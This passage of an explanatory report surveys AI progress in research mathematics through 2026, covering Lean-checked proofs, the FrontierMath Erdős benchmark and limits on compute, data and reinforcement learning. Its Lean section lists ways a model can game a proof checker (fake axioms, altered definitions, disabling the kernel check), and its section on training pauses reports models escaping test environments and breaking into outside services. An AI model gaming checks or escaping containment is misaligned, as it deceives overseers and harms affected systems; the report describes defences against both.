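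Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. The Lean check is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but does not show that the paper's argument is correct. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results. The newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 of them as significant. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many and warned that the others could contain errors. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Three weeks later, the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, and a result on Yang–Mills theory.

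### The dispute over Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

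The committee had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but said it did not claim to fully understand the written proof. At first it published only the code. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it also released the manuscript after objections, including some from mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results.

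Woit disputes that the result settles even half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing the limit's important properties. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, nevertheless calls the proof a very important milestone.

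These views are compatible, because a correct theorem can be an important advance without meeting the terms of the prize. Lean cannot settle which theorem the prize requires. Woit's objection to OpenAI's broader claim about the Standard Model of particle physics is harder to answer, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

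The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s equals

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function, ζ(s), to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis holds, the error grows only slightly faster than √x. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives a weaker limit, because it says only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1.

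On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Forecasters had again expected slower progress. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, according to Understanding AI.

The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far too many for anyone to read. Checking it meant answering three questions:

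- Does the code state the right theorem? The Lean community confirmed that the statement is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib.
- Does the proof assume anything extra? Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a mistake through? Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

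On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. This is much stronger evidence than a company's claim or a quick reading by experts. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every wider version. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

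Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well. Alpöge himself says he has not mastered all the mathematics in it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation for colleagues. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with some of them months earlier.

### What the announcements leave out

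In a 2026 lecture, Tao warned that most evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out his four concerns:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often do not disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
- It is unclear how much mathematicians guided the models.
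- It is often unclear how much of a solution already existed in published work.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

The Riemann proof illustrates the third concern. Alpöge worked on it with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He chose the general direction, while Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing methods and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His account gives more detail about human guidance than many announcements do, but it does not show whether Claude could have succeeded with a less expert partner. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that his announcement also left out which version of Claude he had used.

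OpenAI's models wrote the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to OpenAI's disclosures quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). These dates don't show how many agents OpenAI used, how many attempts failed or how much the work cost. The proof relied on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s, so AI may have contributed persistence more than new ideas to this proof.

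Other evidence shows that mathematicians outside the companies use AI widely. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that AI has probably sped up mathematical discovery, but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure.

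### Tests under fixed conditions

FrontierMath Erdős addresses most of Tao's concerns. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It had to write a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or false.

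GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third solution because it cost $405. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, but the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts each.

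These results probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's written proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

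A project called First Proof avoids this problem by using human referees. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In the second round, they ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and thirty experts reviewed the proofs without knowing their source. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. These problems were probably easier than Bloom's, since each already had a short proof.

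The number of FrontierMath Erdős problems solved by people and AI systems rose quickly, reaching 17 of 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI may have solved so many because its unreleased model is much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, or because it spent far more than $300 per problem. Epoch AI would need to run that model under the same limits to distinguish between these explanations.

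## How far compute, data and methods can still grow

AI systems can solve harder problems if developers spend more on each attempt or build stronger models. Spending per problem can rise until it exceeds what an answer is worth. A stronger model needs more training compute, better data or better methods. None of these approaches had clearly stopped working by the end of November 2026, but reinforcement learning, which grew fastest, can't keep growing as fast as it did at first.

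### Larger training runs

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training compute for the best models grew much more slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of them used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

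GPT-4.5's scores suggest that more pretraining compute still improves models, though some people had concluded that it no longer did. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, so their methods should be similar. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it scored on or above the Llama trend. However, it came out two years after GPT-4, so better data or methods could have hidden a smaller gain from compute.

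A more likely explanation for GPT-5 is that pretraining still worked but had become poor value. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same spending on post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. Large models also cost more to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's output price as $150 per million tokens, ten times that of GPT-4o.

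Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to use reinforcement learning at that scale. OpenAI rarely discloses training compute, so outsiders can't easily check this forecast.

Larger training runs also create engineering problems. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. He wanted better fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run with 100,000 chips has a failure every 26 minutes, and a run with a million has one every 2.6 minutes.

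In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest limits. That is about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4.5. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in mid-2029.

Money for larger training runs could run out sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost around $500 million. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and each dollar buys 40 percent more compute every year, a leading run would cost about $23 billion in 2028 and $290 billion in 2030.

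OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Those data centres will be used to run experiments and serve users as well as to train models. Spending on this scale could pay for a few more years of fivefold annual growth, but is unlikely to sustain that rate until 2030.

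### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly after 2024 because developers had used so little compute on it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its training problems. If these averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.4 percent of the compute used for pretraining. This estimate assumes about 8 operations per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters.

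Tripling post-training compute raises total compute by only 2 percent when post-training uses 1 percent as much as pretraining, but it doubles the total when the two are equal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and to ten times the amount in a year. Epoch AI therefore expected the early growth to last little more than a year from September 2025. By July 2025, xAI had already indicated that it used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

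The most careful public measurements of what more reinforcement learning buys come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. (A GPU is the kind of chip that developers use most for training.) They found that accuracy on mathematics problems kept out of training follows

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

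where C is the compute for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. For example, take R₀ = 20 percent, A = 60 percent and B = 1. The model reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 56 percent with ten times more compute and 59.6 percent with a hundred times more. The last tenfold increase adds less than 4 points.

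The researchers called their best combination of methods ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest accurately, in one case up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the method mainly affected how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final score with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. More reinforcement learning therefore improves a given model only up to a limit, which better pretraining can raise.

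### Toby Ord's objection

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns even before it reaches any ceiling. By his reading of two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more thinking time raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, it would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more thinking time.

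If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, the first hundredfold increase uses about as much compute as another pretraining run, and the second uses about as much as 100 runs. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the benefit of a new GPT generation, which has 100 times more pretraining compute. He also thinks much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to think for longer, which takes more compute for every question.

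Progress doesn't have to follow o1's curve, which describes one method from 2024 applied to one model. ScaleRL showed that better methods can reach the same accuracy with much less compute. Epoch AI was more optimistic than Ord about the early returns, judging that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Its estimate that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute supports this, although the error range is wide.

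Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another reply in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that performance improves steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, as it did with pretraining compute, both in mathematics competitions and on a wide range of other tasks. Ord's argument also assumes this, so the disagreement is about how steep the improvement is. Anthropic has not published the measurements that could settle it.

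Ord's arithmetic is strong evidence that the cheap part of the growth is over. It is weaker evidence that progress in mathematics will be slow, because developers can also improve the base model, the training problems and the method. The results of 2026 are evidence against an early halt to progress, but the companies disclosed too little about their training to show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

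### When human text runs out

Pretraining text is the input with the most clearly fixed supply. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

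A simple calculation gives a similar date. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, an increase of about 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2027.

Pretraining can still grow before new text runs out. At the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 100 times the compute of GPT-4.5. To make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, developers can use ten times as many tokens per parameter, but they would then use up the text with a tenth of that compute. Epoch AI notes that there is too little text for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's.

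Training data could run short in mathematics earlier than in other subjects, because so little of the web is mathematical. Shao and colleagues collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from Common Crawl, which was nearly all that their search could find there. Better filters, books and papers can add to this total, but they can't increase it a thousandfold.

Reinforcement learning needs problems instead of text, and the supply of useful problems shrinks as models improve. If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will be correct 85 percent of the time, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a group. R1-Zero's 26,000 mathematics problems were hard enough in January 2025. A model that solves nearly all AIME problems needs harder ones, and there are only 30 new AIME problems a year. Developers can pay experts to write more. Epoch AI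 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks and automatic checks for reinforcement learning.

### Problems that models write and Lean checks

Formal proof offers a way around the shortage. A model can write a statement in Lean, try to prove or disprove it, and train on any proof that Lean accepts. AlphaProof did this with 80 million statements translated from about a million problems. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, so the supply of problems is practically unlimited. The proofs could also be used as training text for other models.

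The first danger is cheating. A model under pressure to produce accepted proofs may find ways to get one without doing the mathematics, and reinforcement learning would reward it for that. Adamczewski and Bloom describe several methods that their FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has to block:

- The model proves a statement that only resembles the one it was given.
- It changes a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true.
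- It adds the desired result as an axiom.
- It switches off Lean's kernel check, or runs code during compilation that tampers with the verdict.

Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against all of these. It compiles the proof in isolation, compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. This largely prevents cheating, provided that the trusted copy states the right problem.

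Mistranslation is harder to prevent. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation of a − b + b = a is false for a = 3 and b = 5. Even experts can state a problem ambiguously. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one Erdős problem in which the word "density" had three possible meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third version remains open.

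Mistranslated statements can also make up most of what the model learns from. Suppose 60 percent of statements are translated correctly and the model solves 5 percent of those, but it solves half of the mistranslated ones because most of them are easy to disprove. Out of 100 statements, it solves 3 correctly translated ones and 20 mistranslated ones, so 87 percent of its successes come from translation errors. The model still learns valid reasoning from them, but mostly the kind needed to find simple counterexamples.

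People can check the translations for a benchmark, but not for 80 million training problems. Bloom reviewed all 18 machine-written statements in FrontierMath Erdős, and the other 50 came from a public collection. Developers can use several translations of each problem and compare the results, but this doesn't catch a mistake that all the translations share.

Models can generate endless theorems that are true and correctly stated but that nobody would want to prove, and checking them in Lean doesn't show which ones matter. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that coming up with the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Lean's library also limits what a model can easily state. If training moves towards fields that the library covers well, scores on formal tests could keep rising while research in other fields benefits much less.

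The best evidence that systems can improve by training on their own checked proofs is that some have gone on to solve problems chosen by people. AlphaProof did this at the 2024 IMO, but its weakness in combinatorics suggests that more checked statements don't guarantee equal progress in every area of mathematics.

### Better methods, and the compute they need

Better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that, with post-training included, they reduce it about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the reduction is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his guess could change from one day to the next. Over two years, that range compounds to between 4-fold and 2,500-fold.

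Direct comparisons support the lower half of this range. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad multiple-choice test, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's studies estimated, because the study treated all companies as equally efficient at any given time.

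Training compute currently grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, for a combined 50-fold. If compute stopped growing, progress on a logarithmic scale would slow by about 41 percent. The slowdown would be 70 percent if efficiency grew only twofold a year, and 29 percent if it grew 50-fold.

The real slowdown could be larger, because efficiency gains may also depend on compute. Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Part of the measured progress therefore appears only because runs keep growing. Ho accepts that this matters but points out that models improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

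Researchers also need compute to find new methods. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If budgets stopped growing, experiments would compete with training for the same chips.

Mertens and colleagues draw the most pessimistic conclusion. They think progress among the best models may slow significantly if compute growth slows. Between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, they credit compute with a rise of 2.9 in the log-odds of a right answer and shared progress in methods with only 0.7. (Other effects were partly negative, so the total rise was 2.5.)

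This again depends on a doubtful estimate. The compute figure used for GPT-4.5 is about 19 times as high as it would be if the model had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute accounts for 1.9 of the rise instead of 2.9, which is still most of it. The warning therefore holds for models without reasoning training, the only ones in the main analysis. It is much less informative about the reasoning models that now lead in mathematics.

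The optimistic case is that AI systems will do more of the research themselves. Suppose doubling the research effort leads to r doublings of efficiency, and more efficient AI researchers increase the effort in proportion. If r is 1.2, each round of doublings produces a larger one, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the rounds shrink, and an initial doubling of efficiency leads to only about 3.3 doublings in total, a tenfold gain. Ho reports that published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, and that a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent acceleration even if r is above 1.

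There is some evidence that this feedback has begun. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). This speedup is large, but it doesn't show that each gain leads to a larger one.

### What an attempt on a hard problem costs

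FrontierMath Erdős gives the best public figures on the cost of attempting a research problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures within the rules, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Six successful attempts at the easier conjecture cost between $47 and $271. In the less systematic attempts with larger budgets, one solution cost $1,384 and took 84 hours.

Spending more produced more solutions, but with steeply falling returns. Because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, the failed attempts in the benchmark run cost $545 to $572 each instead of staying within the intended $300 limit. The run must therefore have cost about $37,000 at real prices, and it solved three conjectures, counting the one over the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 in total, and the rest of that money produced only two more solutions.

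OpenAI's own cost figures look far lower. In August 2026, it presented results on ten problems and put the total cost at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. It did not make clear whether this included failed attempts, which account for nearly all of the cost in FrontierMath Erdős.

Prices for a given level of ability fall quickly. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The best model in a series can still become more expensive. GPT-6 Astra, for example, costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If prices for this level of ability fall only tenfold in a year, a solution that now costs $10,000 on average will cost $1,000. Lower prices won't help with problems that the best model can't solve at any affordable price, which will require a better model.

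Running thousands of agents in parallel saves time more than money. A thousand attempts of 72 hours each would take one agent more than eight years, while a thousand agents would finish in three days. At $300 per attempt, the total cost is $300,000 either way. Because Lean checks each proof, the developer doesn't need a vote among the attempts to pick a correct one.

The benefit of running more agents depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A thousand agents have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one proof if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but only a 1 percent chance if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 further attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the average chance of success is probably below 1.7 percent, so at $300 per attempt a solution would cost at least $17,000 on average.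 For some of the conjectures, the chance may be practically zero.

Separate agents also can't build on each other's unfinished work. Hasan and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, one long attempt beats many short ones when a workable strategy is very rare and carrying it out takes more than one block of computation. Agents that share partial results might do better, but there is little controlled evidence. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model could delegate work to other agents. On an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, the same set-up solved no more than a basic agent did.

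### Pauses in training

Safety problems slowed training in 2026, even though developers had the money and chips to continue. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its most advanced research.

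In similar incidents at Anthropic, four of its models reached real computer systems during security tests because a test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. The halt covered higher-risk training environments and some security tests, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing.

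OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training, which now runs without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

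On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

These pauses are small setbacks compared with the overall growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-day delay forgoes about 5 percent growth and a six-week delay about 20 percent. Data centres also keep growing during a pause, so the next run can be larger. Longer or repeated pauses would matter more, especially if each new generation of models escapes its test environment in new ways.

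Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects in which to train a model safely, because the model can write proofs and Lean can check them without an internet connection. But the strongest mathematical models are general ones, so halting general training would also delay progress in mathematics.

### Signs that a cause is failing

For each cause, the table lists the current growth rate, the nearest limit, and a result that would be strong evidence against further gains from it. Several of the rates are rough estimates.

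| Cause | Current rate | Nearest limit | Observation that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 5 times a year for the largest runs, but less for most leading models | Money, then power and chips by about 2030 | A model with ten times more pretraining compute, but the same data quality and post-training, does no better on new problems |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 10 times every four months in 2025, too fast to last | Its cost now rivals that of pretraining | Accuracy levels off in long runs even with larger base models and harder problems |
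| Human text | Training sets grew about 2.7 times a year from 2020 to 2024 | Developers use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032 | Larger models gain little because they have to reread the same text |
| Generated and checked problems | No reliable estimate | Wrong translations and a lack of worthwhile statements | Millions more checked proofs bring no gain on problems that people choose |
| Methods | About 10 times a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 | Compute for experiments | The compute needed to reach a fixed score on new problems stops falling |
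| Computation per problem | Price of a given ability falls at least 9 times a year | Problems on which almost every attempt fails | Ten times the budget solves almost no further problems in FrontierMath Erdős |
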